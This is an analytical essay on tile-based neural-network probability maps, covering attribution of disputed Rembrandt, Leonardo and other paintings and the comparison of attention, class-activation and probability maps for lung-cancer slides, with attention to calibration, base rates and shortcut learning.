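### Agreement and conflict with scholars

The Franks made maps of three other paintings with a disputed or altered surface. The Kassel museum's portrait of Saskia, Rembrandt's wife, and the *Flora* in New York have both been restored. The Gemäldegalerie in Berlin stopped attributing *The Man with the Golden Helmet* to Rembrandt in 1985.

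| Painting | Passage | Scholars' view | Network's classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Wtenbogaert* | Hand | By an assistant | Not Rembrandt |
| *Saskia* | Face | Almost entirely overpainted | Partly not Rembrandt |
| *Saskia* | Background | Overpainted as a whole | Partly not Rembrandt |
| *Flora* | Hand with flowers | Authenticity in question | Rembrandt |
| *Flora* | Face | Much of the original surface lost | Not Rembrandt |
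| *Golden Helmet* | Helmet and face | Circle of Rembrandt | Rembrandt |

*Saskia*, with an overall probability of 0.78, is the Franks' best example of a map that reveals later changes. Van de Wetering describes a "porcelain-like" layer over the face, and the Franks find the face disappointingly featureless. But the map only partly matches the overpainting. Van de Wetering says a restorer overpainted the whole background when the panel was cut down, whereas the Franks take the map to suggest little or no overpainting to the right of the head. The network also rejected only part of the face, although almost all of it is overpainted.

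In *Flora*, the network attributed the hand with the flowers to Rembrandt, although van de Wetering doubted it. To find out whether the colour had spilled over from nearby areas, the Franks cut out the hand and classified it separately. The network decisively classified it as Rembrandt's. They did the same with hands by other artists, which the network correctly rejected. This test for spillover would be just as useful for Wtenbogaert's hand, collar and hat, but the Franks don't describe one for that portrait.

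*The Man with the Golden Helmet* is the clearest conflict. The network gave it 0.85 and rejected only the robe and its transition to the face. The museum's scholars had objected that the contrast between the helmet's thick paint and the flat face, robe and background was foreign to Rembrandt. In reply, the Franks question attributions that rely on fine surface features, because their own network does badly when restricted to fine detail. This argument is weak, because a network's failure does not show that experts fail too. A pixel in the Franks' images covers about 0.4 mm of canvas, and a photograph flattens the paint, while a conservator can examine its thickness directly.

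The Franks argue more convincingly that the RRP (Rembrandt Research Project), a committee of Dutch art historians, usually assumed one person had painted a whole picture. If a workshop divided the labour, Rembrandt could still have painted the helmet even though the robe is rough. In *This AI Can Spot an Art Forgery*, Frank (2021) still hoped scholars would reconsider the attribution.

The network's attributions matched the scholarly consensus for all but one of six Rembrandt paintings whose attribution had changed over time. The exception was the helmet painting. But a footnote in the Dutch masters paper gives different probabilities for four of the six.

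| Painting | Main table | Footnote |
|---|---|---|
| *The Man with the Golden Helmet* | 0.85 | 0.88 |
| *Portrait of a Young Gentleman* | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| *Portrait of Elisabeth Bas* | 0.39 | 0.17 |
| *The Polish Rider* | 0.57 | 0.92 |

*Salient Slices* gives the same values as the main table, so the Franks presumably intended those. The footnote may come from another version of the network, since the values in *Salient Slices* are weighted averages of two models. Every painting gets the same classification under both sets of values, but the classification of *The Polish Rider* is nearly undecided in one set and nearly certain in the other. The overall probability can also depend on how readily a model accepts borderline paintings, as *A Neural Network Looks at Leonardo's(?) Salvator Mundi* (2020) found for the *Salvator Mundi*.

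A Swiss company, Art Recognition, later analysed *The Polish Rider* section by section with its own network. The Art Newspaper's *Can AI shed new light on how much of The Polish Rider* (2024) reports that the network gave most sections a 69% to 83% probability of being by Rembrandt, but rejected the hooves, parts of two legs and the ground beneath them. Restorers had repainted these areas after someone cut a strip from the bottom of the canvas. The result agrees with the RRP's final opinion that Rembrandt painted the picture but left it partly unfinished, and that someone else later completed some of it. The result is not fully independent, however, because the company trained its software in what to look for in this painting and "what not to be fooled by".

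The company treats anything above 60% as convincing evidence, so the Franks' 0.57 would not meet its threshold, though the numbers come from different networks and may not be comparable. The same article corrects a common story, which the Franks repeat, that the RRP once rejected the painting. The rumour came from a remark by the committee's chairman in a 1984 book review.

The network also classified *The Auctioneer* as not by Rembrandt, giving it a 0.29 probability of being his, which agrees with scholars who consider it the work of a follower. *Attribution and Evaluation of Works of Art* (Colizzi, Soares da Costa Filho and Lorusso, 2026) suggests an inconclusive attribution to the circle of Aert de Gelder, one of Rembrandt's followers. Its best model was about 72% accurate on paintings from Rembrandt's circle.

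The consensus can also change. *The Art and Science of Reattributing a Rembrandt* (Otis, 2026) reports that the Rijksmuseum attributed the *Vision of Zacharias in the Temple* to Rembrandt in March 2026, after a two-year investigation. In 1960, experts thought it was probably by an associate in his workshop. A network that attributed it to Rembrandt would have been counted as wrong for more than sixty years.

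### Face-sized tiles and brushstroke-sized tiles

The Franks trained separate networks on tiles from 100 to 650 pixels wide. For Rembrandt, accuracy was highest at 450 pixels, roughly the size of a sitter's face. Accuracy was little better than chance on tiles small enough to show only brushstrokes.

For Van Gogh's landscapes, the best tiles were much smaller. In the Dutch masters paper, accuracy was 88% with 100-pixel tiles (4 cm of canvas) and 90% with 150-pixel tiles (6 cm). A weighted combination of the two reached 94% on 51 test paintings. Larger tiles gave steadily worse results. The Franks conclude that imitators differ from Van Gogh in brushwork and from Rembrandt in composition.

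A 450-pixel tile contains all the detail of a 100-pixel tile and also shows how the smaller parts fit together. If the network succeeds only with the larger tile, it probably needs something that extends over more than 4 cm. The texture of a single stroke or the mixture of colours in a small area is therefore unlikely to explain its success. The network could be using, for example, the proportions of a face, the gradual change from light to shadow or the position of a collar. Rembrandt's sitters may also have dressed or posed differently from those of other painters, and the network could have learned a shortcut based on those large-scale differences.

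For Van Gogh, the inference is weaker because a large tile also contains the brushstrokes, which the network should still be able to use. The Franks suggest that other artists composed landscapes much as he did, or that his own compositions varied too widely. A simpler explanation may be the number of examples. At an overlap of 50%, the Van Gogh paintings yielded 10,700 training tiles of 100 pixels but only 245 of 800 pixels, and a network with few examples easily learns irrelevant details. This problem affects the Rembrandt result less, because the larger tiles did better despite being fewer. But quantity still mattered, as increasing the overlap from 50% to 92% raised the number of training tiles from about 1,000 to over 15,000 and accuracy from 83% to 100%.

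The result shows only that this network could not use Rembrandt's brushwork at this resolution; the brushwork may still be distinctive. The Franks also tried images with 50 pixels per centimetre, but accuracy fell and blur in the photographs became visible. Case Western Reserve University's *Case Western Reserve researchers using AI at hair-width scale to reveal Renaissance* (2026) describes mapping the microscopic surface texture of paintings by El Greco instead of using ordinary photographs, and reports that the texture holds clues to their authorship. The engineer C. Richard Johnson, who had analysed Van Gogh's brushstrokes, later became sceptical of such methods. Wasielewski's *Computational Formalism* (2023) reports Johnson's objections that strokes are rarely individual, are sometimes invisible and can change during an artist's life.

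Van Gogh worked alone, so his paintings are also a useful check on the maps. Any blue area in a genuine one is almost certainly an error, unless somebody has repainted it. The Franks found fewer such areas than in the Rembrandts, and the correctly classified Van Goghs usually scored above 0.9. But in *Green Wheatfield with Cypress*, the map prominently marked a house as not his. The Franks suggest that the house's brushwork was uncharacteristic of Van Gogh, at least compared with the training pictures, where it was more common among other artists. By the same reasoning, the blue on Wtenbogaert's hand means that the hand looks unlike the Rembrandts in the training set, which doesn't necessarily mean that somebody else painted it.

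The training set also matters for *Three Pairs of Shoes*, a Van Gogh still life that scored only 0.54 with a network trained on his landscapes. The network rejected a deliberate imitation by John Myatt, a well-known forger, with a probability of 0.29.

### A cat, a clock and the temptation of a story

The Franks contrast their task with deciding whether an image contains a cat or a clock. For that simpler task, they write, researchers can analyse the intermediate layers and find the features that contribute most, such as the cat's eyes and ears. But the differences between a painter and his imitators are "infinitely more subtle", and the features that predict the answer form no unifying theme. Their network therefore "resists reverse engineering", and they cannot say why larger tiles made it worse at recognising Van Gogh.

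Part of the difficulty lies with the viewer, since a CNN performs the same kind of arithmetic on cats and on portraits. Wasielewski describes an experiment in which a network sorted artworks into portraits and landscapes, and researchers generated images of what it associated with each category. The image for portraits showed rough figures wrapped in drapery. Drapery is a poor definition of a portrait, but viewers can recognise it, as they can a saint's emblem in a painting, and criticise the network for relying on it. If the Rembrandt network relies on some relation between light and shadow across a whole cheek, there may be no word for it, and a picture of the pattern might mean nothing even to an expert.

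People tend to fill this gap with a story. For the map of Wtenbogaert, a convincing one is that Rembrandt painted the face during the short sitting and an assistant added the hand and the hat afterwards. The Franks warn against letting the coherence of such a story "inflate the accuracy of the technique", and insist that an explanation must have predictive value. Wasielewski notes that art experts, similarly, seem to accept an algorithm's judgement when it confirms what they already believe or suits their institution.

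The Franks attribute blue areas to an assistant in one painting, to overpainting in another and to worn paint in a third, and where none of these fits they can appeal to spillover. Each explanation is plausible, but together they make it hard to show that a map is wrong. The Art Newspaper's article goes further by attributing the difference between the 69% and 83% sections of *The Polish Rider* to Rembrandt's studio, though those 14 points could just as well come from the condition of the paint or from the training set.

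In a fairer test, art historians would list the doubtful passages in several paintings before anyone made a map. Researchers would then count how often the network rejected those passages and how often it rejected others. The hat in the portrait of Wtenbogaert could be a small test of this kind. If someone added the hat later, an X-ray or a sample of the paint layers might reveal the change.

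## Salvator Mundi: how far a probability map can be believed

In 2017 Christie's sold the *Salvator Mundi* as a Leonardo da Vinci for $450 million. The painting shows Christ raising his right hand in blessing and holding an orb in his left. Scholars disagree about how much of it Leonardo painted. The Franks applied their tile method to the question, but they had far less material than for Rembrandt.

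Experts attribute fewer than 20 paintings to Leonardo in whole or in large part. *A Neural Network Looks at Leonardo's(?) Salvator Mundi* used 12 of them for training and only two images for testing: *La Belle Ferronnière*, which is generally accepted as his, and *La Bella Principessa*, a pastel of disputed authorship. The Franks kept the pastel for testing partly because every model that did well on the other test images also classified it as a Leonardo, which makes it a weak test.

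Their first network, with five convolutional layers, classified 32 of the 33 test images correctly (97%), and a larger network with eight layers classified all of them correctly. But 31 of the 33 were by other artists, so a program that always answered "not Leonardo" would have scored 94%. The Franks guarded against this by rejecting any model that missed either Leonardo. Even so, a model that recognises only 70% of Leonardos has a 49% chance of recognising both.

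The best eight-layer model gave the *Salvator Mundi* an overall probability of 0.74, and the best five-layer model gave it 0.62. To see how much these numbers depended on the choice of comparison paintings, the Franks shuffled those paintings into four random splits and trained new models on each. The table shows the eight-layer results, where a false positive is a painting by someone else that the model classified as a Leonardo.

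| Random split | Accuracy | False positives | Probability for *Salvator Mundi* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 2 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 97% | 1 | 0.55 |
| 1 | 91% | 3 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 91% | 3 | 0.81 |
| 2 | 82% | 6 | 0.93 |
| 3 | 100% | 0 | 0.55 |
| 3 | 97% | 1 | 0.64 |

Across these seven models, the probability rises with the number of false positives. A fitted straight line starts at about 0.57 for a model with no false positives, rises by about 0.07 with each one, and accounts for 81% of the variation (R² = 0.81). The highest probability, 0.93, comes from the model that most often misclassified other painters' work as Leonardo's.

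Leniency does not explain all of the variation, since two models with perfect test scores gave the painting 0.74 and 0.55. The Franks trust the 0.74 more because they balanced the kinds of painting in that model's training and test sets by hand. They suspect that the other model, whose paintings were split at random, got its perfect score by luck. They may be right, but two Leonardos in the test set are too few to show it. All the models in the table gave the painting a probability above 0.5, so the label varies less between models than the probability does.

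Two of the random splits each produced a pair of equally accurate five-layer models that classified another disputed painting, the *Madonna Litta*, in opposite ways. The best eight-layer models all classified it as not by Leonardo.

### The blessing hand

The maps vary less than the overall probabilities. The two main maps and one from a random split all mark the blessing hand and part of the background as not by Leonardo, and all show the face as strongly red. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the random splits changed only the comparison paintings. All the models learned from the same 12 Leonardos, so if those contain few hands in a similar light, all the models could make the same mistake.

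Art historians cannot settle the matter, because they disagree about the blessing hand. In 2012 Carmen Bambach suggested that much of the original surface might be by Leonardo's pupil Boltraffio, but she named the hand among the passages by Leonardo. Frank Zöllner finds its flesh pallid and waxen, as in a number of workshop paintings. The Franks cite both and call their map "not unreasonable". The map's blue hand agrees with Zöllner, but a red one would have agreed equally well with Bambach, so a specialist's view would have supported the map either way.

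Damage does not explain the colours well either. The Franks suggest that heavy restoration may account for the blue in the background, but the face was also badly damaged and it is red. They conclude from this that the restorer did a magnificent job.

The Louvre examined the painting in 2018 and prepared a book about it, which it never published. The Art Newspaper, which saw a copy, reports that the upper part of the blessing hand lies directly on the black background, unlike the rest of the picture. The Louvre's experts concluded that Leonardo had not planned the hand at first and added it later. The newspaper compares this finding with the Franks' map, which also marks the hand as different from the head. But the Louvre still attributes the hand to Leonardo. A painter who returns to a picture later may work differently, so a blue patch on the map could reflect either Leonardo's later work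 or a pupil's.

### What 0.85 means for a tile

Suppose a tile on Christ's cheek gets a probability of 0.85. This means that the tile's features favour Leonardo over the comparison painters, based on what the network learned from training tiles of both. It does not mean that Leonardo painted 85% of the tile, or that the whole painting has an 85% chance of being his. Navigating.art's *What a confidence score can’t tell you* similarly distinguishes between the score for one image, a system's accuracy over many images, and the historical probability that an artist painted a work.

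The classifier also has only two classes to choose from. A modern restorer's work belongs to neither group, but softmax must still divide the whole probability between "Leonardo" and "not Leonardo", so retouching that looks more like the Leonardo group will appear red on the map.

If the network is calibrated, the 0.85 can be read as a frequency, but only for a collection like the one used to test its calibration. To run that test, researchers take examples of known authorship that were not used in training, group them by the network's probability, and count how many in each group are genuine. Here is an invented result for 200 paintings.

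| Probability given | Paintings | Average probability | Actually genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 40 | 0.60 | 22 (55%) |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 60 | 0.80 | 39 (65%) |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 100 | 0.96 | 84 (84%) |

This network is overconfident in every group. The expected calibration error summarises the gaps by averaging them, with each group weighted by its size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert \text{share genuine}_b - \text{average probability}_b \rvert$$

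Here $n_b$ is the number of paintings in group *b* and $N$ is the total. The result is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.12 = 0.115, so the stated probabilities are off by 11.5 percentage points on average.

Such a test needs many paintings. If a perfectly calibrated network gives 20 paintings 0.85 each, 17 should be genuine, but the number could easily be 14 or 20 by chance. Two Leonardos are too few to tell whether the Franks' 0.74 should have been 0.6 or 0.9.

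### Many tiles, one painting

The many tiles in the Franks' maps are not independent pieces of evidence, so their odds can't simply be multiplied. A probability of 0.85 corresponds to odds of 5.67 to 1. If ten tiles with that probability were independent, multiplying their odds would give about 34 million to 1 in favor of the painting being a Leonardo.

But the tiles share a photograph, a varnish, a state of preservation and usually a restorer. If the photograph has a warm tint that the network associates with Leonardo, all ten tiles will score too high together. They also overlap, by 94% for the Leonardo training tiles. Statisticians estimate how many independent observations a group of correlated ones is worth with the formula

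$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

where $n$ is the number of tiles and $\rho$ is the average correlation between them. With 100 tiles and a correlation of 0.5, the result is about 2.

The Franks average the tiles' probabilities instead of multiplying their odds, which avoids the absurd total. But the average may not be calibrated even if every tile is. Ten tiles at 0.85 average to 0.85, which is right for the painting if they all repeat the same evidence but too low if they are independent, since ten independent tiles would justify near certainty.

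*Patch-Based Spatial Authorship Attribution in Human–Robot Collaborative Paintings* (Chen and Alves-Oliveira, 2026) shows how few paintings a large set of tiles can come from. The researchers scanned seven abstract paintings by one artist and eight by a robot arm, and cut the scans into 136,977 tiles, each covering about 6 mm of the painting's width. They treated the painting, not the tile, as the statistical unit, and tested each painting with a network trained only on the other 14. The networks classified 88.8% of the tiles correctly. By majority vote of the tiles, they classified 13 of the 15 paintings correctly, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 60% to 98%. The tile figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers kept the version of each network that did best on the painting held out for testing.

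### If one candidate in ten is genuine

A calibrated probability also depends on how common genuine works are. The Franks trained with roughly equal numbers of Leonardo and comparison tiles. Suppose a network trained this way is perfectly calibrated for a collection in which half the paintings are genuine. Among 100 paintings with a score of 0.85, 85 would be genuine.

Now suppose that only one candidate in ten is genuine. For every genuine painting there are nine others instead of one, so the 15 become 135. Of the 220 paintings with this score, 85 are genuine, which is 39%. In general, if $p$ is the probability from the balanced collection and $\pi$ is the share of genuine works among the candidates, the corrected probability is

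$$p' = \frac{p\,\pi}{p\,\pi + (1-p)(1-\pi)}$$

| Share of candidates that are genuine | Corrected probability for a score of 0.85 |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.85 |
| 1 in 4 | 0.65 |
| 1 in 10 | 0.39 |
| 1 in 20 | 0.23 |

The last row is realistic. Jane Kallir, the leading expert on Egon Schiele, writes in *In the age of AI, can art expertise be digitised?* (2026) that her institute receives more than 100 submissions a year, about 95% of them fakes, forgeries or misattributions. She adds that she and her staff can easily recognise most of these. The share of genuine works should therefore be higher among the paintings that still divide experts, and the *Salvator Mundi* had passed many such checks before the Franks classified it.

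The correction assumes that the impostors among the candidates are like those in the training set, only more common. If they are better imitations, for instance because a pupil painted them beside the master, even the corrected number is too high.

### Paintings with a known answer

The best check on a map is a painting with a documented history. El Greco's portrait of Cardinal Tavera was slashed to pieces in the Spanish Civil War and then restored. A team at Case Western Reserve University analysed a scan of its surface. Photographs of the damage provide "an answer key", the physicist Kenneth Singer says in HKAAA's *Researchers train AI to attribute paintings based on detailed brushstroke analysis*. He says the network found the restored areas and also marked one area with no obvious restoration, which a conservator was to examine.

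The *Salvator Mundi* lacks this kind of test, but Singer's remark doesn't include figures for how much of the restoration the network found or missed. The team's published paper covers two other El Grecos. Van Horn, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *PATCH*, again work from surface scans, but need no examples of any artist's work. They take two regions of a painting, cut them into 1 cm squares, and train a network to tell which region a square came from. If the network does no better than chance, the regions probably have the same author, and if it succeeds, something about them differs. The researchers repeat this for every pair of regions, link those the network could not tell apart, and look for clusters among the links.

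They developed the method on 25 paintings of lilies, each known to be by one of nine art students. The method's scores imply that it recognised 20 of the 23 pairs by the same student and wrongly matched only 2 of the 277 pairs by different students. They tuned the method on these same paintings, so it may do less well on others.

El Greco's *Baptism of Christ* can partly test the method because some of the painting's history is known. An unknown artist altered the landscape at the bottom long after delivery, and somebody later removed part of the alteration. The method grouped the rocks there with Christ's legs in a small separate cluster, which Van Horn and colleagues count as a success. The other three clusters roughly match the areas that scholars divide between El Greco and his son. The researchers still lean towards a single painter, because these three clusters have many links between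 them, far more than the students' paintings had. The differences between the clusters could come from different brushes, a changing technique or failing health.

Scholars attribute all of the second painting, *Christ on the Cross*, to El Greco, yet the method still found two weakly separated clusters. Documented retouching in the figure of Christ could explain them, though the researchers think damage to the canvas is a likelier cause. The blessing hand in *Salvator Mundi* may also differ from the face for reasons unrelated to who painted it.

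Intermediate probabilities are similarly ambiguous. Chen and Alves-Oliveira also had the artist and the robot paint five canvases together, and applied their network to areas where both seemed to have worked. They measured the network's uncertainty by entropy, which is 0 when it gives one painter a probability of 1, and 1 when it gives each a probability of 0.5. Entropy was 64% higher in these areas than in the paintings by one painter. A green or gold region on a map like the Franks' could therefore mean that two painters worked there, although the researchers chose the mixed areas by eye and had no record of who made each stroke.

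Tiles have produced much higher accuracy for Jackson Pollock's paintings. University of Oregon's *Artificial intelligence can spy art forgeries, UO study finds* describes a network trained on tiles of several sizes from nearly 600 Pollocks, imitations and other abstract works. The network distinguished the Pollocks from the other works with 98.9% accuracy. The method suits Pollock because his poured paint forms similar patterns at every scale, so a corner of a painting resembles the whole. The researchers intend the network for use alongside materials analysis and visual inspection.

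The chance that a painting the network accepts is genuine depends on the base rate as well as the network's 98.9% accuracy. Richard Taylor, the physicist who led the study, mentions the dream of finding a Pollock in the attic. If one attic find in a hundred is genuine, and the network is right 98.9% of the time about both Pollocks and imitations, only 48% of the finds it accepts will be genuine.

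### A Rubens and a Caravaggio in dispute

Most owners of a disputed painting have no known answer to check an attribution against, and some turn to a company for an analysis. Art Recognition, the Swiss firm that analysed *The Polish Rider*, has made several claims since 2025 that specialists reject. Harris (2025), in *Did AI just authenticate a version of one of Rubens’s most famous*, reports that in March 2025 the firm presented a version of Rubens's *Bath of Diana*, long thought to be a copy, and said that Rubens had painted part of it. The chairman of the Centrum Rubenianum, a centre for research on the artist, replied that a condition report makes clear that the work "is not the real thing".

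In *AI Fails Again*, Busiakiewicz (2025) points to a further complication: a badly damaged fragment in Rotterdam may be the original on which the many copies are based. Partial authorship is plausible in principle, because Rubens worked with assistants and had them copy his designs. Partial authorship is also very valuable, since a Rubens today costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a workshop copy, according to CODART, a network of curators of Dutch and Flemish art.

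The dispute over Caravaggio's *Lute Player* involves three versions. Nobody seriously doubts the one in the Hermitage. In 1990 Keith Christiansen of the Metropolitan Museum declared the Wildenstein version an original and the one from Badminton House a copy. Sotheby's sold the Badminton picture in 2001 as "circle of Caravaggio" for £71,000. Art Recognition's *Caravaggio’s Lute Player* reverses this ranking, giving the Badminton version 85.7% and the Wildenstein version 38%. It describes the analysis as an empirical "tie breaker" that agrees with research into the pictures' ownership and technique.

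Clovis Whitfield, the art historian who bought the picture in 2001, says it corresponds exactly to a biographer's 1642 description, down to the dew on the flowers. The Irish Times' *AI analysis finds €81,000 painting dismissed as copy is a work of* (2025) also quotes a lute maker who finds many faults in the Wildenstein instrument. But Christiansen wrote to Whitfield's co-owner in 2007 that no modern scholar would ever entertain the attribution. Christiansen declined to comment for the article, but Kallir reports that he disputes both of the company's conclusions. George Gordon of Sotheby's sees no recent change in scholarship that would alter the 2001 view. The auction house's catalogue had mentioned a possible painter, Carlo Magnone, who, according to a 1642 record, copied a *Lute Player*.

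Even on the generous assumption that the company's numbers are calibrated for a balanced collection, they can settle an attribution only when the other evidence is about evenly divided. A result of 85.7% multiplies the odds in favour of the Badminton picture by six. That should raise an initial estimate of 50% to 86%, but an estimate of 1%, which is already more than Christiansen's letter allows, only to 6%. The 38% for the Wildenstein picture is even weaker evidence. A person 90% sure that it was genuine should remain about 85% sure, whereas Art Recognition considers a credible claim of authenticity almost untenable at a score that low without extraordinary support.

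It also matters whether the Hermitage version was among the training images, because a close copy of a picture the network was trained on may score well no matter who painted the copy.

Carina Popovici, the company's head, told CNN that its models learn from accepted works and close imitations, and that she wants them to help experts rather than replace them. She admits that "we don't really, really know for sure" how the models reach their conclusions. Holland's *Masterpiece or cheap copy?* reports her strongest test on paintings whose status was already known, in which the models classified every painting in a set by the convicted forger Wolfgang Beltracchi as fake. That is encouraging, but a model that rejected everything would also pass, so the test needs to include genuine paintings by the artists he imitated.

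The same article describes two analyses of the *de Brécy Tondo*, a disputed Raphael. Researchers at the University of Bradford compared its Madonna's face with that of the *Sistine Madonna* and concluded that both were "undoubtedly" by the same artist, while Art Recognition gave an 85% chance that Raphael had not painted the tondo. Art Recognition then published its Raphael images. The art historian Sharon Hecker wants to be able to repeat any such study on the same data and get the same result. The Franks' random splits suggest the harder test of changing the comparison paintings to see how much the percentage changes.

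## Lung tumour slides: attention, class activation and probability maps compared

Unlike disputed paintings, tumour slides are available in the hundreds with an accepted diagnosis, and specialists can outline the tumour for comparison with a map. Frank trained networks to distinguish two lung cancers, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. Pathologists know roughly what to look for, since adenocarcinomas often form glands and squamous carcinomas often produce keratin, the protein of skin and hair. But Frank considers this one of the hardest tasks in slide classification.

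A slide is a scan of a thin slice of tissue, from 10,000 to more than 100,000 pixels along each side. CNNs generally work best on images smaller than 600 by 600 pixels, and at full resolution a tile 512 pixels wide covers about 0.026% of a typical slide. Frank therefore shrank each slide to at most 6,000 pixels on its longer side, so that each tile covers about 28 times as much tissue. He then selected tiles by entropy (about 41% passed) and averaged their probabilities, as he and Andrea Frank had done for Rembrandt.

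Frank used 84 slides, half from each of the two cancers, and divided them into training and test sets in three ways. Average accuracy was between 88% and 91%, depending on tile size. These figures may be slightly too high, because he tested the models from all 35 rounds of training on the same test slides and looked for a peak in accuracy.

His list of slides also shows a possible shortcut. Each slide's name contains a code for the institution that supplied the tissue. All 42 adenocarcinomas came from four institutions, and the 42 squamous carcinomas came from 19 others. A network could therefore do well by recognising how an institution stains or scans its slides, much as the COVID-19 networks could recognise where an X-ray came from.

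Frank's additional test on 12 unusual-looking slides partly answers this worry. At the best tile sizes, the network classified 11 of them correctly. Frank describes the slides as mostly from other sources, but only six are, judging by their codes, and one of the remaining six also appears in the main set. Five of the six slides from new sources are adenocarcinomas, and with only one error overall, the network must have classified at least four of these correctly. A network that had learned only the look of the four original sources would not be expected to do so. Still, 11 of 12 is the best result among twelve tile sizes, and one more mistake would have lowered it from 92% to 83%.

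### The argument against Grad-CAM

Frank complains that Grad-CAM gives no rationale for a classification, and he also considers it impractical for whole slides. Each Grad-CAM map covers a single tile, which in an earlier lung study was perhaps 0.0045% of the slide. A readable map of the whole slide would be impossibly large.

This argument against Grad-CAM is a good one for tiles cut at full resolution, but it is weaker for Frank's shrunken slides. Those slides average 8.5 million pixels, which makes about 28 tiles of 550 by 550 pixels per slide. About 12 of them pass the entropy test, and a pathologist could look through that many maps. Frank also rules out overlapping the maps to fill the gaps between them, because each contains unique information. But software could average overlapping Grad-CAM maps pixel by pixel, as it does with probabilities, if it did not first rescale each map to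 its own maximum.

The probability map has the advantage of using one scale for the whole slide. Frank also argues that large tiles make it clinically safer, because the critical anatomy will probably be coloured, along with some of the area around it.

### Missing evidence and healthy tissue

Frank's published map shows a squamous carcinoma, with red and gold marking evidence for that cancer on the same scale as in the Rembrandt maps. Regions that the network misclassified or never examined have no colour. Frank leaves them uncoloured because they "do not contribute to the classification". That is true of the unexamined regions, but the misclassified ones lower the average.

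Suppose that 100 tiles of a squamous slide pass the entropy test. The network gives 60 of them a probability of 0.9 and the other 40 a probability of 0.2, so the average is 0.62. Another slide has the same 60 tiles, also at 0.9, but is otherwise blank glass, so the average is 0.9. If the tiles don't overlap, Frank's colours produce the same map for both slides, although only the first decision is close. The Rembrandt maps avoided this by using green and blue for evidence against the painter.

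Nobody knows which regions of a new patient's slide the network has misclassified, so the only regions software could leave out are those that disagree with the network's overall answer. The resulting map would always appear to support the diagnosis.

Healthy tissue belongs to neither of the network's two classes, but the network must still assign it to one, so a red region may be healthy lung. The entropy test does little to prevent this, since healthy tissue can look as varied as a tumour.

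The forced choice can also change the diagnosis. If 30 of 100 tiles show squamous carcinoma and score 0.95, and the 70 healthy tiles average 0.5, the slide scores 0.635 and gets the right label. If the healthy tiles average 0.3, the slide scores 0.495 and is labelled adenocarcinoma, even though the network classified every tumour tile correctly. Frank acknowledges that his method works best on slides that are mostly tumour, or where the errors on healthy tissue are split equally between the two cancer types. Otherwise, he writes, the task has three classes, and the network should be trained on slides that experts have divided into regions.

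Frank also says that his maps do not rank regions by importance. Every remaining tile counts equally in his average, so a region covered by a hundred remaining tiles influences the result far more than one covered by three, even if both are the same red. A tile with a higher probability still adds more to the result than one with a lower probability.

### Attention pooling

Most recent slide classifiers learn how much each tile should count. They can then give healthy tissue little weight without anyone having outlined it, because training requires only one label for the whole slide. Researchers call this multiple instance learning. Ilse, Tomczak and Welling (2018), in *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning*, introduced the usual way of combining the tiles, called attention pooling. A network first converts tile *k* into a list of features $h_k$. The attention weight of the tile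 and the combined features $z$ of the slide are

$$a_k = \frac{\exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_k)\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left(w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\right)}, \qquad z = \sum_k a_k h_k$$

Training sets the constants in $V$ and $w$. Tanh keeps values between −1 and 1, and the division makes the weights of all tiles add up to 1. A final layer computes the class score from $z$. The network does not score individual tiles, and Ilse and his co-authors regard the attention weights as a proxy for such scores.

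Lu, Williamson and colleagues (2020), in *Data Efficient and Weakly Supervised Computational Pathology on Whole Slide Images*, developed this into CLAM, a widely used program for slides. CLAM computes a separate set of attention weights for each class. It also trains the tile features so that the most and least attended tiles of a class form separate clusters. On the two lung cancers, its AUC was 0.956. AUC is the chance that a random slide of one type scores higher for that type than a random slide of the other. On 131 slides from a hospital that supplied no training slides, the AUC was 0.975. Lu and colleagues say the attention maps show the relative contribution and importance of every region to the prediction.

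An example with three tiles shows why this can be wrong. Suppose the final layer is a plain weighted sum and a positive score means squamous carcinoma. The slide's score is then the sum of each tile's class score multiplied by its attention weight.

| Tile | Attention weight | Class score | Contribution (weight × score) | Probability from this tile alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | −1 | −0.7 | 0.27 |
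| B | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.98 |
| C | 0.1 | 6 | 0.6 | 0.998 |
| Whole slide | 1 | | 0.7 | 0.67 |

The network classifies the slide as squamous, although tile A, which has the most attention, counts against that class. The contribution column is in effect a class activation map, with tiles in place of cells. The brightest tile is A on the attention map, B on the class activation map and C on the probability map.

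Removing one tile at a time, and rescaling the remaining weights to add up to 1, shows which tile the answer depended on. Without A, the probability of squamous carcinoma rises from 0.67 to 0.99. Without C, it falls to 0.53. Only removing B lowers it below 0.5, to 0.47, even though B ranks first in neither the attention map nor the probability map.

### Giving each tile a sign

In *Additive MIL*, Javed, Juyal and colleagues (2022) list several faults of attention maps. One is that attention weights are always positive, so the map does not separate evidence for cancer from evidence against it. A benign growth that resembles cancer may get a high weight because it is strong evidence against cancer, and it then looks the same on the map as a tumour. A single set of weights also does not show which class a tile supports. CLAM helps with this by using separate weights for each class, but these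 are also always positive. If the final layers are more complicated than a weighted sum, two tiles may jointly provide evidence that neither provides alone, and the map does not show this.

Their remedy is to change the order of the calculation. An ordinary network combines the tiles and then applies its final layers, here written $\psi$. The additive version applies the final layers to each weighted tile and then adds up the results:

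$$\text{score} = \sum_k \psi(a_k h_k)$$

Each tile contributes positively or negatively to each class's score, and these contributions add up exactly to that score. On 1,002 slides of the two lung cancers, accuracy was almost the same as with ordinary attention pooling (88.6% compared with 88.3%). On kidney cancers, it rose from 87.8% to 91.5%.

The maps also helped explain mistakes. In one case, the network misclassified a kidney cancer because it mistook the adrenal gland, which was rare in the slides, for a different type of kidney cancer. The attention map also marked the gland but did not show which class it supported.

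For display, Javed and colleagues convert each contribution to a number between 0 and 1, with 0.5 as neutral. Tile B's contribution of 0.8 would become 0.69. The result looks just like a probability map, but the probability that B shows squamous carcinoma is 0.98, not 0.69.

Javed and colleagues call the contributions exact, which is true in the sense that they add up to the score. They are less reliable for predicting the score when a tile is missing. Subtracting A's contribution of −0.7 from the score of 0.7 gives 1.4, but the score without A is 4.67, because B and C receive its weight.

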